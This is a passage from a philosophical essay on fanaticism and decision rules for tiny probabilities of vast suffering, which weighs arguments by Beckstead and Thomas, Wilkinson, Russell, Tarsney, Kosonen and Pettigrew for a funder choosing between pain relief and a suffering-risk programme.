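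### Three hundred good trades

Hardly anyone thinks Pascal should pay, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why he shouldn't. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person almost certainly dies that night.

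A funder can get into the same position. Suppose it could prevent 10^6 years of severe suffering for certain, and each new offer cuts the probability of success by a tenth but multiplies the suffering prevented by ten.

| Trades accepted | Probability of success | Years of severe suffering prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10^6 |
| 1 | 90% | 10^7 |
| 2 | 81% | 10^8 |
| 10 | 35% | 10^16 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 10^56 |
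| 100 | 1 in 38,000 | 10^106 |
| 300 | 2 in 10^14 | 10^306 |

Each trade multiplies the expected value by nine, so someone who maximizes expected value will accept all 300. But the argument doesn't depend on expected value theory. It requires only that each trade is an improvement and that "better than" is transitive, meaning that an option which beats a second one also beats everything the second one beats. It follows that a 2 in 10^14 chance of preventing 10^306 years of suffering is better than preventing a million years for certain. The trades could continue past 300, so the argument applies to arbitrarily small probabilities.

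Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of risky choices has at least one of three unattractive features. A theory can accept the final gamble, which they call recklessness and most others call fanaticism. It can be timid, which means that at some point it lets a person refuse a slightly lower probability of a benefit, however much larger the benefit becomes. Or it can give up transitivity, which lets someone prefer each ticket to the one before it and still prefer the first ticket to the last, so the devil could trade them through all the tickets and back to the first. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they think the paradox makes it fair to take the idea more seriously.

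### The price of timidity

Beckstead and Thomas find timidity even less plausible for bad outcomes than for good ones, partly because extra years of a bad life do not seem to get less bad as they add up. A 50.1% chance of a thousand years of severe suffering is surely better than a 50% chance of 10^20 years. The exact numbers vary between timid views, but each view implies that in some comparison of this kind the smaller catastrophe is not preferable, however large the other one becomes.

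Timid views also make the better choice depend on events that the choice cannot affect. Suppose option B creates *n* good lives with a tiny probability *q*, while option C creates more than a trillion times as many with a probability *p* that is more than a trillion times higher. C is obviously better. Now suppose that, whatever anyone here does, *n* good lives will exist in a distant galaxy in exactly those cases where C would succeed. Across the whole universe, B now results in *n* good lives with probability *p* + *q*, and C results in over a trillion times as many with the very slightly lower probability *p*. For some values of these numbers, a timid view implies that C is not better, purely because of the lives in the distant galaxy.

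Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2020) goes further and recommends accepting fanaticism. He doubts that our feelings about small probabilities are reliable. In studies he cites, jurors were just as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million, and people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people round 1% down to zero, their sense that 10^-14 cannot matter is weak evidence. The studies weaken the intuition against fanaticism, but they give no positive reason to think that a probability of 10^-14 should decide anything.

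His strongest argument concerns someone who rejects fanaticism and turns down a long shot in favour of a sure benefit. This person cares about the total value of all of history but is very unsure how good or bad life was in the ancient Indus Valley, a civilization about which historians still know little. If that uncertainty is wide enough, adding it to both options makes the long shot at least as likely as the sure benefit to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. Nearly all decision theorists agree that an option with this advantage, called stochastic dominance, is better, so this person should now take the long shot.

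Suppose, however, that years of research could settle exactly how good life in the Indus Valley was. That value would then be a fixed amount added to both sides, and whatever it turned out to be, the person would go back to preferring the sure benefit. They would have to choose the long shot today while knowing that learning more would make them reject it, which Wilkinson considers more absurd than fanaticism.

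### Why the arguments do not settle it

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that the general principles behind these two arguments actually conflict with fanaticism. The argument about the distant galaxy draws on separability, the idea that anything a choice leaves unaffected should make no difference to which option is better. Russell adapts a proof that this idea clashes with stochastic dominance if only the number of happy lives matters:

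1. Lottery W flips a coin until it lands heads. It creates 2 happy lives if that takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on.
2. Lotteries X and Y each have the same probabilities as W, but with one life fewer in every outcome. W is therefore better than X and better than Y.
3. By separability, W here and another copy of W in a distant galaxy, run on the same coin flips, are together better than X here and Y there.
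4. One extra coin can link X and Y. If it lands heads, X creates 1 life and Y creates twice W's result minus 1. If it lands tails, they swap. Both lotteries keep the probabilities from step 2.
5. X and Y together now always create exactly twice W's result, the same as two copies of W. They cannot be both equally good and worse.

Wilkinson's argument has a similar weakness. It relies on the principle that an option is not better now if it would not be better no matter what one learned. Fanaticism violates this principle. A fanatic can construct a lottery like W that is better than every possible outcome of that lottery. If one such lottery is slightly better than another, the fanatic prefers it now, but knows that any result it gives will be worse than a chance to play the other.

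Weaker versions of both principles avoid the contradictions and still support fanaticism, but Russell sees little reason to believe the weak versions without the strong ones. He says he does not know whether fanaticism is true.

One of Russell's examples matters particularly to people with suffering-focused views. A natural way to escape fanaticism is to limit how much good extra happy lives can add. In the example, *n* happy lives have a value of −2^(−n), which rises from −1 towards 0 but never passes it. If unhappy lives count as negative values of *n*, 20 of them have a value of −2^20, or about −1.05 million, and 40 have a value of −2^40. A one-in-a-million chance of 40 unhappy lives then has an expected value of about −1.1 million, which makes it worse under this formula than 20 unhappy lives for certain. Limiting the value of happiness does not prevent fanaticism about suffering, and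 in this case it leads to an extreme form of it.

Recklessness has drawbacks apart from the final gamble. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless person will also prefer any chance of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit. They imagine that our descendants can either build an extremely good society or look for a way to create infinite value, which is in fact impossible. Reckless descendants would probably devote nearly all their resources to the search. Each failure would make them more certain that it was hopeless, but they would continue unless they became completely certain.

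In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2024) declines to choose among the three options. He regards formal decision theory as a model of rational choice that is useful for some decisions and breaks down for others, much as physicists use both quantum mechanics and general relativity without having reconciled them. He thinks it is rational to disregard the model's results when probabilities fall below some vague threshold.

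Richard Yetter Chappell, another philosopher, objected in the comments that anybody who would respond in some way to every one of the devil's offers will be reckless, timid or non-transitive, whether or not they write down a theory. Schwitzgebel answered that it is reasonable not to commit oneself in advance to offers so remote from experience. This is a fair reply about the devil's offers, because nobody will face them. It helps the funder less, because the funder has to decide how to spend the $10 million. Schwitzgebel also declines to say where the model stops working. He mentions 1 in 10^30 as a cut-off someone might use, but even the lowest estimate of the difference the targeted programme would make, 10^-18, is a trillion times higher.

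### Whether suffering risks depend on fanaticism

Even if fanaticism is true, the funder still would not know whether to choose the targeted programme, because fanaticism implies only that *some* catastrophe would be bad enough to justify it. The programme concerns a catastrophe of 10^20 years of severe suffering, and the series of trades above reaches those stakes after 14 steps, when the chance of success is still 23%.

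If each trade cuts the probability by a tenth, the funder would have to accept 306 trades to get from a certain 10^6 years to a 10^-14 chance of 10^20 years, and the stakes would rise by only about 11% each time. Each trade roughly breaks even, so a slightly cautious person could refuse it without being timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. At the most favourable estimate of the difference made, 10^-8, the funder would face 175 trades, with the stakes rising by about 20% each time. The funder therefore needs a more demanding principle than fanaticism, one that weighs probability and scale more or less in proportion.

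The funder might also not need to rely on tiny probabilities. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that suffering risks are too likely for the comparison with Pascal's mugging to apply. It cites the many separate pathways to such outcomes and the familiar causes of mass suffering. Tyrants have inflicted it deliberately, factory farming produces it through indifference, and hunger and predation have caused it for as long as animals have existed. New technology adds to these causes, as industrial warfare did in the twentieth century, and in a larger population, a disaster affecting a tiny fraction of all beings could still cause astronomical suffering. The organization asks for suffering risks to receive weight in proportion to their importance and does not claim that they outweigh every other concern.

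People and nature have caused suffering on a large scale, which is a good reason not to treat the probability of cosmic-scale suffering as zero. It is weaker evidence of how large that probability is, because both may never operate on a cosmic scale.

A related defence is that people routinely take precautions against risks of around one in a million, and nobody calls this Pascal's mugging. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because an engine failed. Airlines nevertheless train pilots to land on the remaining engine, and pilots plan for a failure before every take-off. Astronomers track asteroids although the chance of a planet-killing impact is about 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million per century. These examples suggest that one in a million is not too small a probability to act on, though they do not show that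 a probability of 10^-60 deserves the same attention.

All the advisers' estimates of the catastrophe's probability, from 10^-6 to 10^-1, pass this test. But the funder is paying to reduce that probability, and every estimate of the reduction, from 10^-18 to 10^-8, fails it. The reduction can be tiny even when the catastrophe is fairly likely. If the catastrophe is 10% likely and $10 million removes one part in 10^13 of the risk, the funder's contribution lowers the probability by only 10^-14.

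Ordinary precautions would often fail the test too if judged by the difference they make. A single pre-flight briefing removes only a small part of a risk that is already below one in a million. Similarly, in an election with 10 million voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million, depending on how close the race is. Voting can still be worthwhile for someone who cares about the whole population, because although a larger electorate makes a deciding vote less likely, the result also affects more people.

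These comparisons are fair only if many small contributions add up to a substantial effect. The table below is based on the assumptions that a seat belt prevents a death on one trip in 10 million and that the effect of spending on the catastrophe is proportional to the amount spent. The second assumption is generous, because the best opportunities usually run out first. Ten million programmes at $10 million each would cost $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output.

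| Contribution | Difference made by one | Number of contributions | Combined difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing a seat belt on one trip | 10^-7 | 50,000 trips in a lifetime | 1 in 200 |
| One vote in a close election | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 10 million voters | Decides the election |
| Targeted programme, highest estimate | 10^-8 | 10 million programmes | 10 percentage points |
| Targeted programme, break-even with pain relief | 10^-14 | 10 million programmes | 1 in 10 million |
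| Targeted programme, lowest estimate | 10^-18 | 10 million programmes | 1 in 100 billion |

The comparison with voting works well at the highest estimate. The funder contributes to an effort that could eliminate a 10% risk, and the contribution looks tiny only because the effort is so large. At the break-even point, a year of the world's output would lower the probability of catastrophe by just 1 in 10 million. Dividing the work among many funders cannot explain a number that small. The funder would be relying on the size of the catastrophe alone to justify the spending, as Pascal does when he pays the mugger.

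The table also shows why it would be a mistake to judge a single contribution by its size. If a funder split the $10 million into 10,000 grants of $1,000, each grant would make a difference 10,000 times smaller, but together they would do the same amount of good. Judging each car trip in the same way could persuade a driver never to wear a seat belt.

The small probabilities for seat belts, votes and asteroids also rest on evidence. Accident records, polls and decades of observation limit how wrong the numbers can be. An astronomer with a good statistical model could reasonably act on a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing an impact. The funder has no such model for the removable share, and the advisers' estimates of it differ by a factor of 100,000.

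A believable story about how the programme might work does not fill this gap. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger claims no magic powers and asks only for a pint of beer. He appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and to the infinitesimal chance that an everyday action will affect it. Almost anything the funder could do with $10 million, including the pain-relief programme, has some chance of affecting the long-term future. To distinguish the targeted programme from the mugger's request, the funder needs a reason to think that it lowers the probability of catastrophe, and by more than the alternatives do.

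### Fanaticism through moral uncertainty

A funder who rejects fanaticism can still act fanatically because of doubts about ethics. Vinding (2022), in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, discusses views on which preventing extreme suffering takes precedence over preventing any amount of mild suffering. Philosophers call this priority lexical because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Someone who applied such a view strictly to risky choices would give up any amount of certain relief from mild suffering for the smallest chance of preventing a single case of extreme suffering, so the stakes would not need to be astronomical.

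Few people are certain of such a view, but many might think it has a small chance of being right. Suppose a funder is 99.9% confident that a year of extreme suffering is 100 times as bad as a year of mild suffering. The funder gives the remaining 0.1% to a view on which it is 10^12 times as bad, a finite stand-in for strict priority. The average is

0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × 10^12 ≈ 10^9

so the funder should treat extreme suffering as a billion times worse, almost entirely because of a view that they consider very unlikely. If the second ratio were infinite, any credence above zero would be enough to settle every choice.

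This calculation depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. It treats a year of mild suffering as equally bad on both views and lets the badness of extreme suffering vary. The funder could instead treat a year of extreme suffering as equally bad on both views. A year of mild suffering is then one hundredth as bad on the first view and 10^-12 times as bad on the second, and the average is

0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 10^-12 ≈ 0.01

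Extreme suffering is now only about 100 times worse, and the unlikely view has almost no influence. The funder's beliefs are the same in both calculations. To know which calculation is right, the funder would need a way to compare badness across moral theories, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

Solving that problem would not remove the threat of fanaticism altogether. Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar conclusion without comparing theories directly. They assume that each moral theory the funder takes seriously ranks options by expected utility, a version of expected value in which a theory can choose its own scale for how good outcomes are. They assume that the funder's own preferences work in the same way. Finally, if every theory agrees that A is at least as good as B, and at least one says that A is better, the funder prefers A. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies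 that the funder's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions:

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + ... + αₙuₙ

All the weights are positive, so if just one theory puts no limit on how good or bad outcomes can be, its term and the sum can both grow without limit. The funder is then reckless, no matter how little they believe that theory. If the theory has a smaller weight, the stakes just have to be larger before its term dominates the sum.

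Beckstead and Thomas mention two approaches to moral uncertainty that avoid this result. Gustafsson and Torpman defend *My Favourite Theory*, on which a person follows the moral theory they find most likely. A funder whose favourite theory is timid can ignore all the reckless ones. But the funder must also ignore less likely theories when they could break a tie. Suppose an equal distribution is just as good as an unequal one on the funder's favourite theory, but better on every other theory they take seriously. The funder still has no reason to choose the equal one.

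Normative externalists, such as the philosopher Brian Weatherson, might deny that there are interesting rules for acting under moral uncertainty. On their view, what someone ought to do depends on which moral theory is correct, whatever that person believes. This view blocks the argument, since small credences in reckless theories no longer affect what anyone ought to do. It also leaves a funder who is unsure which theory is correct without advice.

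Vinding responds to a different worry, that people who give priority to extreme suffering will neglect everything else. He notes that nobody can reliably tell who is suffering extremely. Severe depression may not look bad to an observer, and a patient who wakes in agony under anaesthesia can appear unconscious. Helping beings who seem to be suffering mildly therefore has some chance of preventing extreme suffering. In his example, a funder can help either a billion small animals, each with a 10% chance of being able to suffer extremely, or a million larger ones, each with a 51% chance. The expected number of animals able to suffer extremely is 100 million in the first group and 510,000 in the second, so the smaller animals come first even though each one probably cannot suffer in this way. Vinding thinks expected value should be a key guide in such cases, but he would add other rules of thumb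 because the estimates may be badly wrong.

Even if the example funder were completely confident in this kind of view, it might not favour the targeted programme. The patients in the present-day programme are in severe pain. If their suffering counts as extreme, both programmes prevent suffering that has priority, and the break-even point stays at 10^-14. The view would favour the targeted programme at any probability, however small, only if it reserved priority for suffering worse than anything the patients experience. The view would matter much more to a funder choosing between the targeted programme and one that relieved mild discomfort.

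## Decision rules that limit tiny probabilities

Being confident in a single moral view doesn't change the example funder's calculation. If the targeted programme lowers the probability of a 10^20-year disaster by more than 10^-14, it has a higher expected value than sparing 10^6 years by relieving pain now. Several rules would change this break-even point by giving less weight to vast outcomes or tiny probabilities. Because of Beckstead and Thomas's choice between recklessness, timidity and non-transitivity, each rule requires the funder to give something up, but what that is differs a good deal between rules.

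### Bounded value

Under a bounded view, each extra year of suffering makes an outcome worse, but by less than the year before, and the total badness never passes a fixed limit. A simple formula with this property is

badness = x ÷ (1 + x ÷ L)

where *x* is the number of years of severe suffering and *L* is the limit. Far below the limit, badness is almost equal to *x*. Far above it, badness is almost equal to *L*.

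Suppose the funder sets *L* at 10^15. The disaster then counts as about 10^15 years instead of 10^20, and the break-even point rises from 10^-14 to 10^-9. The targeted programme is better only if the difference it makes lies in the top order of magnitude of the advisers' range. With a limit of 10^13, the break-even point is 10^-7 and pain relief is better on every estimate. The result depends on the limit, and no evidence can determine what that limit should be. Kosonen notes in *Expected Value Fanaticism* that a very high limit can still lead to choices that seem fanatical.

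The main drawback is that additional victims count for less. If the disaster doubled in size, the additional 10^20 years of severe suffering would count only as much as five billion years in a world that had none. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes a choice between two options whose outcomes depend on a fair coin. If it lands heads, the first option creates many unhappy lives and the second creates far more. If it lands tails, one person gets a lollipop under the first option and two people do under the second. When the unhappy lives under the first option are already close to the limit, the possible extra lollipop can outweigh all the additional unhappy lives under the second.

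Kosonen also proves that bounded theories, when combined with the view that everyone's welfare simply adds up, sometimes favour an option that is better for nobody and worse for some people. Suppose, for illustration, that 10^20 people are at risk. Under option A, there is a 50% chance that all of them suffer for a year and a 50% chance that none do. Under option B, each person has a separate 40% chance of suffering for a year. Option B is better for everyone, but a funder with a limit of 10^15 chooses A, because B makes about 4 × 10^19 years of suffering almost certain, which is already close to the maximum badness, while A offers an even chance of no suffering.

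Defenders of bounded value can reply that the formula guides choices about risk and does not measure how much each victim matters. The standard axioms of expected utility theory require a bounded scale, and *Exceeding Expectations* explains that they leave open how cautious someone should be about goods such as lives saved. If both outcomes are certain, a funder who uses a bounded scale always prefers the smaller catastrophe. This is a good answer to the charge that the funder is indifferent to the extra victims, but it does not answer the lollipop example. A funder with a suffering-focused view will find that especially hard to accept, because the bound has the most effect on the disasters the funder most wants to prevent.

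### Discounting small probabilities

A funder can ignore very small probabilities instead of limiting the stakes. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in the early eighteenth century. In the simplest version, the funder picks a threshold, assumes no outcome with a lower probability will happen, and maximizes expected value.

Kosonen reports some proposed thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. Condorcet reached 1 in 144,768 by similar reasoning. The philosopher Bradley Monton recently suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion. For the funder, the choice of which probability to compare with the threshold matters just as much as the threshold itself.

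| Threshold | Applied to the difference made (10^-18 to 10^-8) | Applied to the catastrophe's probability (10^-6 to 10^-1) |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 10^-4 | Always drops the targeted programme | Drops it if the catastrophe is less likely than 10^-4 |
| 10^-10 | Drops it over eight of the ten orders of magnitude | Always keeps it |
| Monton, 5 × 10^-16 | Drops it only where pain relief was already better | Always keeps it |

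Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that people often confuse small probabilities with small differences in probability. For example, a voter's candidate already has an ordinary chance of winning, and one more vote raises it slightly. Tarsney thinks people should ultimately care about how things turn out rather than the difference they personally make. If he is right, the threshold should apply to the catastrophe's probability, and it would not stop the funder from paying for a change of 10^-13 in that probability.

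**Dividing a risk** can also change the result. Suppose the catastrophe has a probability of 10^-6, well above a threshold of 10^-10. An adviser then divides it into 100,000 equally likely versions that differ in when it starts and how many beings it affects. Each version has a probability of 10^-11, so the funder ignores them all, although the catastrophe is as likely as before. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives the example of a driver who divides the risk of an accident into the risk on each inch of the road. Kosonen considers treating outcomes of equal value as one outcome, but this would not help if each version involved a slightly different amount of suffering.

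Tail discounting avoids the problem. The funder ranks all outcomes from best to worst and ignores a small share of the probability at each end, however many outcomes that share contains. If the share is 10^-10, a catastrophe with a probability of 10^-6 stays in the calculation, whether or not someone divides it into versions. Tail discounting limits the influence of very improbable catastrophes, but not the influence of very small changes in the probability of likelier ones. If a catastrophe has a 10% probability, removing the worst 10^-10 leaves nearly all of that 10%, and a grant that lowers the probability by 10^-13 has the same expected value as it would without discounting.

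Applying the threshold to the difference made has a separate problem, because **small contributions can add up**, as they do with seat belts and votes. Rethink Priorities describes an asteroid on course to end all life, and a billion missiles that each have an independent one-in-a-billion chance of diverting it. If every missile's owner ignores probabilities below 1 in 100 million, nobody fires, even though firing all the missiles would have a 63% chance of diverting the asteroid. The owners could avoid this by considering their combined chance of success, but Kosonen points out that what each should do would then depend on how many others face the same choice, even if they are far away and cannot affect one another.

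This reply also requires the contributions to succeed or fail independently. However many people pay Pascal's mugger, the chance that any of them gets the reward stays tiny, because every payment depends on whether he has magical powers. Grants for the targeted programme may be more like payments to the mugger than missiles, because if the model of the pathway to disaster is wrong, every grant that relies on it fails.

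Kosonen considers **money pumps** one of the most serious problems for discounting. A money pump is a series of choices that leads someone to pay for what they could have kept for nothing. She illustrates one with lottery tickets, and the same thing can happen to a funder with a threshold of 10^-10:

1. The funder holds grant B, which will spare 10^13 years of suffering if researchers make a certain discovery. The chance of this is 10^-6.
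2. If they make the discovery, someone will offer to exchange B for grant A. A spares 10^20 years, but only if a second discovery follows, which also has a chance of 10^-6.
3. Today, A's chance of success is 10^-12. The funder ignores it, so A looks worthless and B looks valuable.
4. After the first discovery, A's chance of success would be 10^-6. The funder would no longer ignore it and would accept the exchange.
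5. The funder foresees this and pays a fee today to prevent the offer. They could have kept B for free by declining it.

A resolute funder could decide today to refuse the exchange and stick to that decision, but would have to turn down what looked like the better grant at the time. Money pumps are a reason to distrust discounting, but they are not a reason to prefer fanaticism, because fanatics are open to them too. In Kosonen's example, a fanatic owns a ticket for a coin-flipping lottery like Russell's, which is worth more to a fanatic than any prize it can pay. Whatever the ticket wins, the fanatic will therefore give up the prize and $100 for another ticket of almost the same kind. Foreseeing this, the fanatic pays $50 now to prevent the trade.

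### Why sure gains cannot always win

Tarsney also argues more generally against anti-fanaticism, which he defines as the view that rationality requires people to give only limited weight to small probabilities. In its general form, anti-fanaticism means that a large enough sure gain must always beat a small enough change in probability, whatever the stakes. The table shows his argument with only three equally likely scenarios. Each entry gives the number of benefits the funder provides in that scenario, where one benefit could be 10^6 years of pain relief.

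| Position | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one trade | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After two trades | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After three trades | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each trade adds one benefit in all three scenarios and takes four away in one of them, a different one each time. A funder who always accepted a one-third chance of the larger loss in exchange for the sure gain would make all three trades and end up one benefit worse off in every scenario. The argument works for any probability. With ten billion scenarios and a loss of ten billion and one benefits, each trade would carry a risk of only 10^-10, but after ten billion trades the funder would again be one benefit worse off in every scenario.

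The argument needs only three premises: any outcome could be better, getting a better outcome for sure is preferable to getting a worse one for sure, and preferences should not be circular. Someone with an extreme suffering-focused view might reject the first, because they think nothing could improve a world without suffering. But Tarsney's parallel argument about losses assumes instead that any outcome could be worse, which their view gives them no reason to deny.

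Bounded value and tail discounting do not produce circular preferences, so they must sometimes favour a tiny change in probability over a sure gain. Suppose there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the disaster will not happen. Under the bounded formula with a limit of 10^15, pain relief has almost no value, because it nearly always comes in a world where suffering is already near the limit. The break-even point falls to 10^-15, so the bounded funder is *more* willing to bet on a tiny change than someone who maximizes expected value.

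Tarsney recommends a middle position, in which neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical preferences are rationally required. Some options are unranked against each other until the funder chooses between them, and later choices must be consistent with earlier ones. A funder offered the trades in the table could make the first two but would have to refuse the third, which leads to a position clearly worse than the start. The funder may therefore choose pain relief over the targeted programme, though Tarsney acknowledges that his only argument for doing so is that fanaticism is counterintuitive.

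### Rounding down when the evidence is too coarse

The rules so far treat a probability of 10^-12 the same whether it comes from a precise measurement or a guess. Rethink Priorities distinguishes the two. A gambler at a well-run casino knows that a roulette wheel has a 1 in 38 chance of landing on 12, but at an unfamiliar casino the gambler also has to guess whether the wheel is fair. Most tiny probabilities in decisions about the future depend on guesses like this about how the world works.

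*Epistemic rounding down* means treating a probability as zero because the evidence is too imprecise to distinguish it from zero. Rethink Priorities compares evidence to a ruler marked only in centimetres, which can show that a board is between 10 and 11 cm wide but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6 cm. Similarly, weather forecasters may be able to distinguish a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%.

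A funder with a decision threshold of 10^-10 would ignore a well-measured chance of 10^-12 and act on a wild guess of 10^-9. Epistemic rounding down could reverse both decisions, and it makes the cut-off less arbitrary by basing it partly on the quality of the evidence. The funder can still believe that maximizing expected value is the right aim at every probability, while admitting that below a certain point nobody has the information to do it.

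The advisers' estimates of the removable share are good candidates for rounding down, because no adviser has data that could show whether the difference made is 10^-14, 10^-16, or zero. If the funder treats the difference as zero, pain relief is the better choice. The case for rounding down the probability of the catastrophe itself is weaker, at least for an adviser who has specific reasons to put it near 10%.

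But if the evidence allows any probability from zero to some small number, the funder has no obvious reason to pick zero. Rethink Priorities considers this objection serious. Suppose the chance that a missile stops the asteroid is somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million. Ignoring that chance seems reckless, because an unnecessary missile would only waste money, while going without a needed one could mean losing everything. Rethink Priorities replies that practical considerations may determine which number in the range to act on. When an underestimate would do much more harm than an overestimate, the funder should choose a higher number.

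Rounding down is easier to defend when errors in either direction could be equally bad. The missile might have a 1 in a billion chance of success, but also a 1 in 5 billion chance that terrorists steal it and use it to steer an asteroid towards Earth. Finding the better option would require comparing several tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate. The same is true of the targeted programme if it might plausibly backfire. If nobody can think of a way for it to do harm, the case for rounding down is much weaker.

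Rethink Priorities also acknowledges that some theories of the world give almost any event a probability of exactly zero, so a person who takes such a theory seriously could claim that zero is always within the range. Rounding down would then always be permissible, however good the evidence.

### Stochastic dominance under background uncertainty

Wilkinson's argument about the Indus Valley relied on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates because both are equally likely to pay at least $1 and only the second can pay $2, even though the first does better if the coin lands heads.

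In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney explores the view that an option is rationally permissible as long as no other option dominates it. Pain relief is more likely to spare at least 10^6 years, and the targeted programme is more likely to spare at least 10^20, so neither dominates. The funder therefore at first seems free to choose either.

Uncertainty about the rest of the world reduces this freedom. Tarsney considers a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. Suppose the gambler cares about the total number of good lives in the universe but has little idea what it is. Take a total of a trillion. If the universe would otherwise fall one or two lives short, a win brings it to at least a trillion. If it would otherwise contain exactly a trillion, a loss takes it below. When these neighbouring totals are about equally likely, there are two ways to gain and only one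 to lose, so the gamble makes a total of at least a trillion more likely. The same is true of every other total, so the gamble dominates doing nothing.

Dominance matches expected value less closely for long shots. In Tarsney's example, a gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death, and the background total has a 95% chance of lying within a range of 1,000 lives. If success saves two lives, expected value favours the gamble when the chance of success is above 25%, and dominance requires it above about 25.2%. If success saves 2,000 lives, expected value favours it above 0.025%, but dominance requires it only above 0.3%. When the alternative to a long shot with an astronomical payoff is saving one life for certain, dominance requires the long shot only if its chance of success is above roughly one divided by the width, in lives, of the middle half of the background distribution. If that width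 is a billion lives, the cut-off is about 10^-9.

The funder's sure option is worth 10^6 years, so a width of 10^15 years equals a billion units and gives the same cut-off. The funder has to choose the targeted programme if the difference made is above about 10^-9, and may choose either programme if it is below that. Increasing the width to 10^18 years lowers the cut-off to about 10^-12, and if the width far exceeds 10^20 years, the cut-off is close to the original break-even point of 10^-14.

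Ignorance about distant galaxies is an odd basis for deciding how to spend $10 million on Earth. Tarsney answers that the case for avoiding dominated options is much stronger than our intuitions about long shots. He also argues that people who care about the total value in the universe can hardly avoid such ignorance, since nobody knows how far the universe extends or how well its inhabitants live. He considers a billion lives a conservative figure for the width of this uncertainty. If the uncertainty is much wider, many long shots that seem optional are required. Tarsney accepts this and says it would be an important discovery, not an objection.

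The rule can also be too permissive. Without background uncertainty (uncertainty about the rest of the world), it would let someone choose a 51% chance of saving ten lives over a 50% chance of saving a thousand. Background uncertainty rules out such choices, but the funder still gets no guidance across most of the advisers' range.

### Extra weight on the worst outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory lets a cautious person give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify. For an option with two possible outcomes,

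value = worse outcome + R(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where *p* is the probability of the better outcome and *R* is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. If R(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. With R(p) = p^1.5, an even chance of seeing 100 new species of bird or none is worth about 35 species for certain, because 0.5^1.5 ≈ 0.35. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, calls this moderate risk aversion.

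For the example funder, the same attitude can have opposite effects:

- **Caution about how the world turns out** favours the targeted programme. If the catastrophe has a 10% probability, it gets a weight of 1 − 0.9^1.5, or about 15%. Each small reduction in its probability counts about 1.4 times as much as before, and the break-even point falls from 10^-14 to about 7 × 10^-15.
- **Caution about making no difference** favours pain relief. The targeted programme's success is then the better outcome, and its weight is the difference made to the power of 1.5. The break-even point rises to about 5 × 10^-10.

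The first effect is negligible compared with the ten orders of magnitude between the advisers' estimates of the difference made. The second is much larger, but it depends on caring about one's own contribution, which Tarsney thinks is a mistake.

Risk aversion has a larger effect on the choice between survival and extinction. Pettigrew imagines four futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life. The last column shows the result of applying the risk function above to his probabilities.

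| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 10^-5 | 3 × 10^-8 |
| Middling | 10^11 | About 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 10^-7 | 1.5 × 10^-7 |

The miserable future is a hundred times less likely than the happy one, but risk aversion gives it almost five times the weight. Making survival more likely raises the probability of both futures in proportion, so it lowers the risk-weighted value. Pettigrew compares a charity that lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 with one that raises it by the same amount. Maximising expected value favours the first charity, but moderate risk aversion prefers the second to doing nothing, and doing nothing to the first. Pettigrew expects many readers to take this as a reason to reject one of the premises, but he does not say which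 conclusion to draw.

He also argues that the result may apply to people who are not risk-averse themselves. In his example, a climber has to decide for a group of eight whether to continue up a dangerous slope, and three of the others would rather turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to the most cautious among them.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, offer the simpler explanation that the climber should not expose people to serious harm without their consent. They also point out that today's choices affect who will exist and how cautious those people will be. Suppose a couple could have a timid child now, with an equal chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, or a bold child later, whose life would certainly be satisfactory. The timid child would have preferred the safe life, and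 the bold child would have preferred the gamble. If the parents have to adopt their child's attitude to risk, either choice is wrong once they have made it.

In their most important reply, they accept the risk aversion but deny that it supports extinction. A funder who wants to avoid a long miserable future can work to prevent its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, shifting probability from misery to a happy or middling future is better than shifting the same amount to extinction. Attempts to hasten extinction would also probably involve violence or dangerous technology, which could make a miserable future more likely. This reply is convincing as advice to a funder, and it favours programmes like the targeted one. The theoretical result still stands, because Pettigrew's ranking would hold if extinction and survival were the only things anyone could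 affect.

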